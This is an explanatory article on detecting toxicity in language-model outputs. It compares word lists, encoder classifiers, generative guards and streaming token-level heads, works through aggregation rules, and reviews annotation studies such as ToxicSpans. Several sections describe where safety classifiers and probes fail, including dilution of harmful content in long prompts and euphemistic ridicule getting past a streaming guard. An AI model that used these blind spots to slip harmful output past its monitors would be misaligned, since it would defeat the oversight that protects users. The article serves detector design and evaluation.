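# Token-level and sentence-level toxicity detection in language model outputs, and why subtle harm is missed

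## What toxicity detectors judge, and in what units

A toxicity detector is a program that estimates whether a piece of text contains rude, demeaning, hateful or threatening language. Publishers have long run such programs on readers' comments. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now also run them on the text a model learns from and the answers it gives. Some detectors score each word or piece of a word, some score each sentence, and some score the whole answer. The usual argument for scoring smaller units is that a single score for a long answer can hide a short toxic passage.

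### Toxicity and harmful content

Researchers have never settled on one definition of toxicity. A widely used one comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Its public description, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Redefining Toxicity*, object that rudeness depends on the reader and the culture. For example, some people would call "I don't like you" toxic and others would not. They also cite a classification of definitions into four kinds, which locate toxicity in the harm done, the ideas expressed, the derogatory words used or the dignity denied. The choice of definition partly determines which units a detector should judge. Checking words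 one by one is enough if toxicity means derogatory words, but harm to a reader may not depend on any particular word.

Studies of language models often use their own definition of toxicity. *CausalDetox* (2026), which tests a way of making models less toxic, gave its human raters an open-ended list that includes slurs, threats and language demeaning people for their identity, but not plain rudeness.

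Harmful content is a wider class than toxic content. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models, which are separate models that judge whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. Their policy for answers has eight categories, including instructions for violence, help with non-violent crime, leaked personal data, encouragement of self-harm and copyright violation. Insults, threats, hate speech and stereotypes all fall into one category, "unethical acts". A guard model's overall accuracy on harmful content is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects insults.

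### One answer, four units

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a spreadsheet total is wrong, and it answers: "The formula counts the header row. Only an idiot would miss that. Change A1 to A2 and the total will be right."

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Idiot" may be one token or two, depending on the model. A span is a series of consecutive characters or words that a person or program has marked as toxic. The table shows what a detector might return for each unit, with invented scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

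| Unit | What comes back for this answer |
|---|---|
| Token | about 27 numbers, all near 0 except 0.95 at "idiot" |
| Span | the stretch "idiot", or perhaps "Only an idiot" |
| Sentence | three numbers: 0.02, 0.90, 0.01 |
| Whole answer | one number: 0.40 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the sentence detector flags this answer and the whole-text detector does not. The two need not disagree, because a well-trained whole-text detector may give 0.90 to any text that contains even one insult.

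The token row describes a detector that rates each token for its own toxicity. Many guards that run while the model is writing instead rate the answer so far. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) train such a guard by labeling tokens before the "onset" as safe and all tokens from the onset to the end as unsafe. The onset is the first character of the earliest span that makes an answer unsafe. If the guard's policy covered insults, its score on the spreadsheet answer should rise at the insult and stay high through "Change A1 to A2", even though that is good advice. These token scores show where an answer became unsafe, so a high score on a later token doesn't mean that token is toxic.

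### Four kinds of detector

The oldest kind of toxicity detector is the word list. Shutterstock, the stock-photo company, publishes one called *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* to keep such words out of its search suggestions, and acknowledges in the notes that what belongs on it is subjective. The makers of C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, used the list to discard every page that contained any word on it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined 100,000 of the discarded pages and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The filter also removed 42% of the pages that an automatic dialect model classed as African American English, against 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. Word lists are still used as one layer among several. *EGS*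 (Fei, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a safety system for educational chatbots, starts from about 20,000 keywords and ranks each by an odds ratio, which is the odds that an unsafe question contains the word divided by the odds that a safe one does. Only the top-ranked words count as severe, and the rest go to a second screening that takes context into account.

Encoder classifiers are language models built to classify text rather than generate it. They process a whole text at once, turn it into a list of numbers and compute a score from those. Perspective API, the best-known service of this kind, gives a whole comment a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity and, on request, for attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. It covers 18 languages and scores each comment without the surrounding conversation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*,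 found 241 papers that use or study it. The service has well-documented faults and closes at the end of 2026. The most used open alternative is Detoxify, trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for cleaning training data, uses the highest of Detoxify's six scores for each text. Its sample configuration keeps texts that score below 0.1, removes those above 0.5, and can have a large language model decide on those in between.

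A generative guard model is a large language model further trained to act as a reviewer. It receives a written policy, the conversation and the answer, and writes its verdict in words. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma work like this, and so does Generative Qwen3Guard, which writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", then a category, then whether the answer was a refusal. Because the policy can be part of the input, a company can change what counts as harm without training a new model. Hartmann and colleagues note that whoever writes the prompt now controls the definition of harm, and that people keep track of prompt versions no better than they did of model versions. These guards normally run only after the answer is complete.

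The fourth kind adds a classification head to a language model. At every token, the model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from the text so far. The head is a small extra layer that turns each hidden state into a probability of harm. In *PGuard* (2026), the head uses the hidden states the model already computes to predict the next token, so the guard doesn't have to reread the text. Stream Qwen3Guard is a separate model with one head for the user's prompt and another that judges each token of the answer. Most streaming guards, which can stop an answer partway through, are of this kind. They still sometimes react to individual words despite using context. Lenin and colleagues report guards that flag "kill the lights" and "coke" when it means the drink.

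### What "token-level" and "sentence-level" leave open

The terms "token-level" and "sentence-level" each conflate three choices that a designer makes separately: the unit that gets a score, the text the detector has processed when it gives that score, and the unit at which people or programs labeled the training data.

Two detectors can both work sentence by sentence and still read different amounts of text. Fei and colleagues split a student's question into sentences, run an encoder on each one alone and keep the highest score, so that a bad sentence isn't diluted by its neighbours. The guard in *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks once per sentence, but each check covers the user's prompt and the whole answer so far. In that paper, the unit determines only when the guard checks the text so far. Token-level checking happens after every token, sentence-level checking at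 the end of each sentence, and whole-answer checking once, after the last token.

Harm often depends on earlier text. In an example from Lenin and colleagues, whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends entirely on what the user asked for. A detector that processes one sentence at a time doesn't have the user's request, but a head that scores single tokens can use it because the request comes earlier in the text it has processed. "Token-level" therefore covers both word lists, which use the least context of any detector, and some detectors that use as much context as any guard could have at that point.

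Marking tokens by hand is slow, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* mentions low agreement between annotators. The Qwen Team instead derived token labels from labels on whole answers. For each prefix, meaning the part of an answer written so far, it had several language models write continuations. A token became a candidate if Generative Qwen3Guard judged at least 85% of the continuations from that point unsafe or controversial. A larger model then read the prefix alone, and the token passed only if that model judged the prefix already unsafe. The first token to pass both tests and every token after it received the whole answer's label. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses no token labels. It reads risk signals from the internal features of an existing model, arguing that guards trained on complete answers already contain such signals, and reports better results than guards trained at the token level.

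| Detector | Gives a score to | Has read | Training labels sit on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | each word | that word | nothing (people pick the words) |
| Perspective API | the whole comment | the comment | whole comments |
| Fei and colleagues' question classifier | each sentence | that sentence | whole questions |
| SentGuard, by Yu and colleagues | each sentence end | prompt and answer so far | answers cut off at a sentence end |
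| Generative Qwen3Guard | the whole answer | prompt and answer | whole answers |
| Stream Qwen3Guard | each token | prompt and answer so far | whole answers, converted to tokens |
| HaloGuard 2.0, by Lenin and colleagues | each token | prompt and answer so far | the point where harm begins |

Token labels sometimes add no information beyond a label for the whole answer. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe answers were harmful from their first token, so all the tokens in such an answer carried the same label. A guard can do well on data like that by judging only the prompt, even when it also has the answer, and this one largely did. Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs in which the same prompt had one safe and one unsafe answer, and it classified 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then added a second training set in which about half of the unsafe answers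 turn harmful partway through.

In this literature, "coarse" and "fine-grained" can describe either how many labels a detector has or how precisely it locates harm in the text. The dispute between token-level and sentence-level detection is about location. Fei and colleagues use the label-count sense when they call Llama Guard 4 coarse-grained because it outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses the same sense when it calls its three-way verdict fine-grained. Generative Qwen3Guard has three severity levels and eight categories for answers but cannot identify the harmful sentence, whereas HaloGuard 2.0 has only two labels and gives a probability at each token.

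### Explicit and implicit toxicity

*Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes explicit from implicit abuse, and most later work builds on that distinction. Explicit abuse is unambiguous in its wording, as with a slur or an open insult. Implicit abuse is not immediately recognizable as abuse, because sarcasm, ambiguous terms or the absence of swearing obscures it. "Only an idiot would miss that" is explicit. Changing the middle of the spreadsheet answer to "People your age usually need a grandchild for this" would make the abuse implicit. That sentence demeans the reader through a stereotype about old people, but none of its words is toxic, so a word list would not flag it. A head that has processed the sentence may well raise its score, but probably near the full stop, because no single token is offensive.

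Sometimes even a full sentence doesn't give enough context to judge toxicity. Waseem and colleagues cite a comment that calls someone's intelligence breathtaking, which was a sarcastic reply to a beauty-pageant contestant who had answered a question badly. *MDIT-Bench* (2025) likewise states in its definition that implicit toxicity may be positive in sentiment.

Other studies use keywords to distinguish explicit from implicit abuse. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) classifies abuse as explicit if it contains slurs or profanity and implicit otherwise, with a further class for harmless uses of the same words. This definition is easy to apply, but it means that a word list containing the same keywords will miss implicit abuse by definition. Testing on implicit abuse is therefore informative only for detectors that use more than keywords.

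Implicit abuse can also be severe, but the phrase "subtle harm" blurs directness and intensity. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025), which merges the labels of 18 datasets, records them as separate properties. For example, a veiled threat can be implicit and grave, while "idiot" is explicit and fairly mild.

### Counting right and wrong flags

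Imagine 1,000 comments, 76 of them toxic. That is the proportion, 7.6%, that Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, report for 1.25 million news comments, where a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters call it so. An imaginary detector gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 57 | 19 | 76 |
| Harmless | 92 | 832 | 924 |

Recall is the share of toxic comments that the detector flags: 57 of 76, or 75%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 57 of 149, or 38%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags by mistake: 92 of 924, or 10%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, sums up the first two in one number:

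F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.51

Most of the flags here are wrong, even with a false-positive rate of only 10%, because harmless comments are so much more common than toxic ones. On a test set that is half toxic, the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would have a precision of 88% and an F1 of 0.81. F1 scores from test sets with different shares of toxic text are therefore hard to compare, and a detector that scores well on a balanced set can still raise many false alarms in use.

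An average false-positive rate can also hide which kinds of comments a detector wrongly flags most often. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5, a general-purpose language model, label the news comments. It flagged 12% of the harmless comments that did not contain the word "you" and 51% of those that contained it four times or more. A single human rater, judged against the other raters, flagged 6% and 10%.

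These rates also need a stated unit, such as tokens or answers. If a detector wrongly flags one token in a harmless 300-token answer, its error rate is only 1 in 300 per token, but the whole answer is lost if a single flag is enough to stop it. Yu and colleagues count a safe answer as wrongly flagged if a guard flags it at any point, so longer answers give the guard more chances to be wrong.

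## How token scores and whole-text scores relate mathematically

An aggregation rule turns the scores for parts of a text into one decision about the whole. For example, one rule counts an answer as flagged if a guard flags it at any point. The choice of rule can matter as much as the scores. The same 20 sentence scores can make a text look nearly harmless under one rule and almost certainly toxic under another.

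### Four aggregation rules

Suppose a detector gives the n parts of a text, which may be tokens or sentences, the scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, each between 0 and 1. Four rules are common:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean | S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Maximum | S = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ |
| Noisy-or | S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ) |
| Flag after k | flag the text once at least k of the scores reach a threshold τ |

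The mean, the maximum and noisy-or each produce a single score S, which the designer compares with a threshold. Noisy-or treats each sᵢ as the probability that part i is toxic. If the parts are independent, the product of the terms (1 − sᵢ) is the probability that none of them is toxic. S is one minus this product, so it is the probability that at least one part is toxic.

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng et al., 2025) uses the flag-after-k rule to stop a language model partway through a harmful answer. With k = 1, the rule flags exactly the texts whose maximum score reaches τ. A larger k gives fewer false alarms but more misses, and the paper leaves the choice of k to the company running the service. For example, a filter for children might use a smaller k than a customer-service bot.

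Many detectors combine these rules. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares six options, including the maximum of rolling means, which averages the scores in a short moving window and keeps the highest average.

### Dilution

Suppose two texts have 20 sentences each. In the first, one sentence scores 0.9 and the other 19 score 0.05. In the second, all 20 score 0.05.

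| Rule | One toxic sentence in 20 | 20 harmless sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Noisy-or | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Maximum of rolling means, window of three | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Flag after 1, τ = 0.5 | flagged | not flagged |
| Flag after 3, τ = 0.5 | not flagged | not flagged |

If one sentence in a 20-sentence text scores 0.9 and the other 19 score 0.05, the mean is (0.9 + 19 × 0.05) / 20 ≈ 0.09, which almost hides the toxic sentence. A lower threshold, say 0.07, would separate this text from one in which every sentence scores 0.05, but it would fail on longer texts. The gap between the two means is 0.85/n for texts of n sentences, so at 200 sentences it is only about 0.004, and ordinary variation in the harmless scores would obscure it.

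Noisy-or has the opposite fault, because many small token scores can combine into a large score for the whole text. It gives the toxic text 1 − 0.1 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.96, but it also gives the harmless one 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) reports a real case in speech recognition. The system gave one speech sound a probability of about 0.02 at each of 130 time steps, and noisy-or turned this into 0.93.

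Dilution also occurs in real detectors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that use a language model's hidden states. The researchers trained most of the probes, and set every threshold, on short prompts. They then tested the probes on attack requests buried in huge amounts of ordinary code, and on harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

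| How the probe combines tokens | Long attack prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weighted average, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single-token scores only | 0.0% | 44.0% |

These prompts are far longer than a chatbot's answers and have nothing to do with insults, so the percentages are weak evidence about toxicity detection. The two rows for the learned weighted average are more relevant. That probe returned one score for the whole prompt both times, and adding long prompts to its training removed nearly all the misses, although training then took 22 times the resources. Dilution therefore comes from how a detector combines its evidence and what it was trained on, and a detector can give one score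 per text without diluting the evidence.

### False alarms

Using the maximum token score avoids dilution, but one wrongly flagged token is then enough to flag the whole text. Suppose a guard wrongly flags each token of a harmless answer with probability 0.001, independently. A 500-token answer passes with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61, so a guard that stops at the first flag blocks about 39% of harmless answers. To block only 1%, it would need a per-token error rate of about 1 in 50,000.

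Requiring three flags makes the guard reject far fewer harmless answers. The probabilities of zero, one and two false flags are about 0.606, 0.303 and 0.076, which add up to 0.986, so the guard rejects only about 1.4% of harmless answers.

However, a fixed k works less well as answers get longer. At 2,000 tokens, the same guard would wrongly flag 86% of harmless answers with k = 1 and 32% with k = 3. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed that on one of their two test sets, their streaming detector and a rival called Kelp both made most of their false alarms in the longest fifth of the safe answers.

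One remedy is to make k grow with text length. *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) does something similar with images of cells, counting an image as positive only when the mean of its part scores passes a learned threshold. That suits a label that describes most of the cells in an image. For toxicity, it would bring dilution back, because a single insult in a long answer would contain fewer than k toxic tokens.

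The figures of 39% and 1.4% also hold only if token scores are independent, and real ones aren't. Neighboring tokens share almost all of their prefix, so a guard that is wrong at one token is often wrong at the next. Statisticians measure this clustering with the extremal index, θ. *Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) reviews this measure. At high thresholds, the maximum of n correlated scores behaves roughly like the maximum of nθ independent ones, where 1/θ is the average size of a cluster of high scores. For example, if each value in a series is the largest of three neighboring random numbers, its high values typically come in threes and θ is 1/3.

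Suppose the guard's false flags come in runs of five, with the same overall rate of 0.001 per token. Then θ = 0.2, and 500 tokens behave like 100 independent ones. Stopping at the first flag wrongly stops 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% of harmless answers, compared with 39% when flags are independent. The three-flag rule also stops about 9.5%, because every run contains at least three flags. That is nearly seven times as many as with independent flags. In an extreme case, the guard flags every token in one harmless answer out of 1,000 and none in the others, so its per-token error rate is still 0.1%, but both rules stop only 0.1% of harmless answers. The theory assumes a series that behaves the same way throughout, which is only roughly true of an answer, but the examples show that the number of answers a guard will stop can't be predicted from its per-token error rate alone.

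Lenin and colleagues describe a kind of error that clusters in this way, which they call a prompt-driven false positive. The guard raises a flag at or near the first token because of the user's prompt, whatever the answer contains. Waiting for a second or third flag probably does little to prevent such errors.

Setting the threshold using whole sequences is safer. *E-valuator* (2025), which covers programs that check the work of AI agents, controls false alarms by basing the threshold on the highest score in each sequence. The maximum over a real sequence already reflects its length and the correlation between its scores, so there is no need to assume that the scores are independent.

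Rules that require more evidence can also miss very short answers. If a chatbot replies only "Idiot", and that word is one or two tokens, a guard that needs three flagged tokens can never fire. Lenin and colleagues therefore considered only rules that can fire on a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Their rule stops an answer when one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens both score at least 0.70. They warn that rules based on long runs or window averages do well on benchmarks whose unsafe answers are long, and that the overall F1 does not show that these rules miss short ones.

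*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models, instead averages a probe's raw scores over 16 tokens during training. The rationale is that harmful content should produce consistent evidence, whereas a false alarm may be a single spike. Averaging is better suited to the paper's target, detailed help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, than to a one-word insult. But if the guard scores all the text so far, its score should stay high after the insult, so averaging only delays the alarm unless the answer ends first.

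### Learning from labels on whole texts

Aggregation rules are also used in training. Labels for whole texts are much easier to obtain than labels for tokens, and multiple-instance learning uses labels on the whole to learn about the parts. *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) introduced the problem with a story about a locksmith. Every member of an office staff has a key to the supply room, but they hand over their whole key chains without saying which key it is. The locksmith has to work out what shape of key opens the door.

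Their real application was drug design. A molecule can twist into many shapes, and an experiment shows whether it binds to its target but not which shape did the binding. They define the label of the whole, f, from an unknown label for each part, g:

f(whole) = 1 if g(part) = 1 for at least one part, and 0 otherwise

A whole is therefore positive if and only if at least one of its parts is. In a test of predicting which molecules smell of musk, the algorithm that searched for the shapes responsible for the smell was right 89% of the time, and algorithms that ignored the problem did very poorly.

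A toxicity model can score each sentence or token in a text and combine the scores using an aggregation rule. Training adjusts the model when the combined score doesn't match the text's label. Some detoxification methods use a model trained this way to guide a language model's choice of words.

The choice of rule affects whether the model learns where the toxicity is. With the maximum, only the highest-scoring part directly receives a correction, while with noisy-or every part does. Wang and colleagues found that noisy-or worked much worse for locating sounds in speech. They trained speech recognizers on recordings labeled with which sounds occurred but not when. The error rate was 41% with the maximum and 92% with noisy-or, compared with 15% for a system that was also given the order of the sounds.

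They trace the failure to two causes. When a model wrongly detects a sound, the error usually spans several neighboring time steps, and noisy-or penalizes each one as a separate mistake. The model therefore learns to avoid high scores. Noisy-or also combines many tiny scores into a high score for the whole recording, so the model can fit the training labels without raising the score at any time step. The two rules did about equally well at identifying which sounds a recording contained, with F1 scores of 50.1% and 49.6%. A model can thus classify whole recordings well and still be useless for finding the relevant part.

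Garg and colleagues train their 2026 detector only on labels for whole answers and combine its token scores with noisy-or, so the risk score can never fall as an answer continues. A 500-token answer stays below their threshold of 0.5 only if its typical token score is under about 0.0014. They acknowledge that the harm doesn't necessarily begin where the risk score crosses the threshold.

Another approach is to train on both kinds of label and penalize contradictions between them. Li and colleagues assume that harmful tokens occur only in harmful answers. They compute the agreement between the whole-answer score c and the highest token score m as

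agreement = 1 − c + c × m

and train the model to raise it. If c is 0.9 and m is 0.1, the agreement is only 0.19, but it rises to 0.91 when m is also 0.9. The formula doesn't penalize a high token score in an answer that the model considers harmless, so the token labels have to discourage that.

The "if and only if" assumption is often false for language. *A bag-to-class divergence approach to multiple-instance learning* (2018) lists text categorization among the tasks that violate it. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey, uses the term "collective assumption" for cases in which several parts decide the label together, such as a traffic jam, which takes many cars. Toxicity can also depend on a combination, as in "Six-year-olds make this mistake. You made it twice," where neither sentence is demeaning alone. The assumption also fails when a news report quotes an insult without being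 toxic itself.

### What fixed word scores cannot do

The simplest token-level detector gives each word a fixed score, whatever the other words are. Four sentences are enough to show that such a detector can't always be right:

1. "It is true that they are honest." (harmless)
2. "It is true that they are thieves." (demeaning)
3. "It is false that they are honest." (demeaning)
4. "It is false that they are thieves." (harmless)

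Let T, F, H and V be the scores of "true", "false", "honest" and "thieves", and let c be the total for the five words that all the sentences share. Suppose the detector adds up the scores and flags a sentence if the sum is above a threshold τ. To be right about all four sentences, it needs

- c + T + V > τ (sentence 2)
- c + F + H > τ (sentence 3)
- c + T + H ≤ τ (sentence 1)
- c + F + V ≤ τ (sentence 4)

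Adding the inequalities for the demeaning sentences gives 2c + T + F + H + V > 2τ, while adding those for the harmless sentences gives 2c + T + F + H + V ≤ 2τ. These results contradict each other, so no set of word scores and no threshold can separate the demeaning sentences from the harmless ones.

The other aggregation rules don't help. Each sentence has seven words, so the mean is the sum divided by seven. The flag-after-k rule is a sum in which every word counts as 0 or 1. Logarithms turn the noisy-or product into a sum. A word that scores exactly 1 under noisy-or would flag every sentence containing it, including a harmless one. The maximum fails because every word in the demeaning sentences also appears in at least one harmless sentence.

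Scoring larger units in isolation doesn't help either. "They are thieves. That is false." and its three variants lead to the same inequalities, with a fixed score for each sentence instead of each word. The proof therefore applies to sentence detectors that ignore neighboring sentences, such as the question classifier by Fei and colleagues, which keeps the highest score. It shows only that these detectors must make some mistakes, not how common such sentences are.

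### Token classifiers that use the whole prefix

The proof depends on "thieves" having the same score in sentences 2 and 4. A classification head on a language model can give it 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, because the model has already processed either "It is true that they are" or "It is false that they are" by the time the head scores "thieves".

At the last token, a token classifier's input includes the prompt and the whole answer, so it can compute anything a whole-text detector can compute from them. If only this last score is used, the token classifier is a whole-text detector. Li and colleagues do this during training, when they judge the complete answer from the model's representation of its last token.

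This equivalence describes what a classifier could compute, but a trained one may fall short of it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of detecting from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true. A classifier trained on all the tokens beat one trained only on the last token in 46 of 48 comparisons. Useful evidence may be easier to extract from earlier tokens, even though the last one comes after them.

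The two approaches still differ in timing. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that a streaming guard lacks the tokens the model has not yet written. "They are thieves" could continue with "so keep away from them" or with "in the film, and they rob a prince." A whole-text detector has the ending when it decides, but a guard that stops the answer at "thieves" never gets it. Because the guard can't undo a stop, its decision depends on the highest score any prefix has reached, even if the complete answer would score low.

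Waiting for more evidence can also let harmful text through. *ADTGuard* (2026), which describes another streaming guard, gives the example of a 236-token answer that ridicules people through euphemistic suggestions. The risk score rose as the suggestions accumulated and first passed 0.5 at token 105, a formatting mark. By then the guard had already released four of the suggestions. The alarm depended on the evidence accumulated in the prefix, not on any single token.

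Token scores and whole-text scores also differ in their training labels. If developers copy the label of a whole exchange to each of its tokens, the same text can get conflicting labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two exchanges with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. The opening is labeled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, so ordinary training pushes its score toward 0.5. To prevent this, the method gives more weight to errors at tokens with high scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then add very little to the training loss, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

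*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of these safeguards, handles the mismatch by combining two training targets. One uses each token's own score to predict the label of the full sequence, which makes training stable. The other uses the highest score so far. This matches how a streaming guard works, but it corrects only the highest-scoring token and can make training unstable. Labels that mark where the harm begins, like those Lenin and colleagues use, avoid the conflict over the shared opening because its tokens count as safe in both exchanges.

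## Annotation studies: which words people mark as toxic, and how well detectors find them

The most direct way to get labels for parts of a text is to ask people which words make it toxic. In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) did this for 11,035 reader comments and released the result as the ToxicSpans dataset. Earlier raters had judged all of these comments toxic, but nearly half ended up with no marked words.

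### How people marked 11,035 toxic comments

The comments come from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments from online publications. The researchers randomly selected 11,000 of the roughly 30,000 comments that at least half of the original raters had called toxic. Three crowd workers then highlighted anything toxic in each comment, using nearly the same definition of toxicity as Perspective API. Workers who thought a comment wasn't toxic, or that all of it was, ticked a box instead. A character counts as toxic in the final data if at least two of the three workers highlighted it.

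The average comment has 208 characters, and the average span marked as toxic has seven, about the length of one word. In the vast majority of comments, the marked spans cover less than a fifth of the text. They sometimes leave out insulting parts. In one comment, the writer tells another reader that survival of the fittest would never have produced them, then mentions their "weak blood" and ends with "Loser". In the final data, "weak blood" and "Loser" are marked, but the opening sentence, which insults the reader in harmless words, is not.

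About 5,000 comments have no marked characters. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give two explanations. One is that marks are kept by majority vote, so if one rater highlights "weak" and another highlights "loser", neither word is kept. The other is that the toxicity sometimes comes from the whole message, as in a complaint that people from Portland keep moving to California and ruining the culture, where no particular word is offensive.

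They also used Cohen's kappa to measure how well raters agreed on 87 comments, with five raters per comment. Kappa is 0% when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 100% when they agree completely.

| Comments | Average kappa for the marked characters |
|---|---|
| 31 comments that all five raters called toxic | 65% |
| 51 comments that most of the five called toxic | 55% |
| All 87 comments | 48% |

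Most of the new raters did not find the other 36 comments toxic, although the original raters had. Those 36 comments are 41% of the sample, close to the 45% of ToxicSpans comments that have no span. Many of the comments without spans may therefore be ones that the second group of raters didn't consider toxic, rather than cases of subtle toxicity. The sample is small, but a researcher could check this with the released data, which record the box each rater ticked.

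The share of comments with no marked span also varies with the procedure. For a contest, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (*SemEval-2021 Task 5*, 2021) asked two to seven raters to mark each comment from the same pool of 30,000. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 6% of the training comments and 20% of the test comments in that release have no span. The 45% in ToxicSpans is therefore not an estimate of how much toxicity is implicit.

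The instructions probably had the opposite effect, encouraging raters to mark words. The contest's raters were told that other people had already judged the comment toxic, and were asked to extract the parts responsible. People given that task will tend to highlight something, so the words they mark may differ from what made the comment seem toxic.

### What F1 means for spans

Both datasets use F1, calculated over characters instead of comments. Precision is the share of the detector's marked characters that the raters also marked, and recall is the share of the raters' marked characters that the detector found.

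Suppose the raters marked "idiot" in "Only an idiot would miss that" and a detector marked "an idiot". The detector marked eight characters, five of them correctly, so its precision is 0.63, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.77. The final score is the average over all comments, usually given as a percentage.

Recall can't be calculated when the raters marked nothing, because that would require dividing by zero. For these comments, F1 is set to 1 if the detector also marks nothing and 0 if it marks even one character. A program that never marks anything would therefore score about 45 on ToxicSpans and about 20 on the contest's test comments. This makes scores from the two datasets hard to compare, and a score in the forties on ToxicSpans much less impressive than it looks.

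### Detector results on ToxicSpans

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested three kinds of detector. Some were trained on the marked spans. Others were trained only on labels saying whether each whole comment was toxic, and the researchers then worked out which words had influenced the classification. The simplest looked words up in a list. The table gives averages over five random splits of the data, except for the last row, which is calculated from the share of comments with no marked spans.

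| Detector | What it learned from | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | marked spans | 63.0 |
| BERT | marked spans | 59.7 |
| Convolutional network | marked spans | 59.3 |
| BiLSTM | marked spans | 58.9 |
| BiLSTM with attention | whole-comment labels | 57.7 |
| BERT with attention | whole-comment labels | 49.1 |
| Word lookup | words inside marked spans | 41.0 |
| Random marking | nothing | 7.3 |
| Marking nothing | nothing | about 45 |

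BERT is an encoder model that Google released in 2018, and SpanBERT is a variant trained to fill in missing stretches of text. A BiLSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text word by word in both directions.

Word lookup did worse than marking nothing would have. It marked every word that had appeared in any training span, so a single span such as "piece of crap" would make it mark every "of". The researchers conclude that toxic spans depend on context. That is probably true, but this lookup is too crude to be strong evidence for it.

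Detecting whether a comment contained a toxic word was much harder for SpanBERT than identifying which word it was. In one test split of 1,001 comments, it made 418 errors. It marked nothing in 217 comments that had a toxic span, and it marked something in 173 that had none. In the other 28, it found the right area but marked too little or too much.

Some of the 173 false alarms are real mistakes, such as one in a comment that quotes "people are dumb" to question it. Others look like gaps in the labels. For instance, SpanBERT marked part of a comment that calls a government cabinet "a cabal of losers", although the raters' majority had marked nothing in it. The researchers also used SpanBERT to study how people and programs rewrite toxic comments politely.

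### Word lists and the SemEval contest

In the contest, 91 teams submitted valid entries. The winners reached an F1 of 70.8 by combining three BERT-based detectors and marking a character if at least two of them did. The median team scored 67.6, and random marking scored 12.2.

The winning team built a baseline word list from words that appeared often inside the training spans and rarely outside them. It scored an F1 of 65.0, with higher precision than the best system in the contest. Adding related words from a thesaurus and word embeddings raised recall but lowered precision, and F1 fell to about 64. Lists from other sources scored between 33 and 61, so performance depends heavily on which words are included.

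A good word list does well because most of the contest's spans are single words, and the most common ones, such as "stupid" and "idiot", occur hundreds of times. But no list is complete, and *SkoltechNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Dale, Markov and colleagues, 2021) found that the number of different words inside the spans kept growing in proportion to the number of comments.

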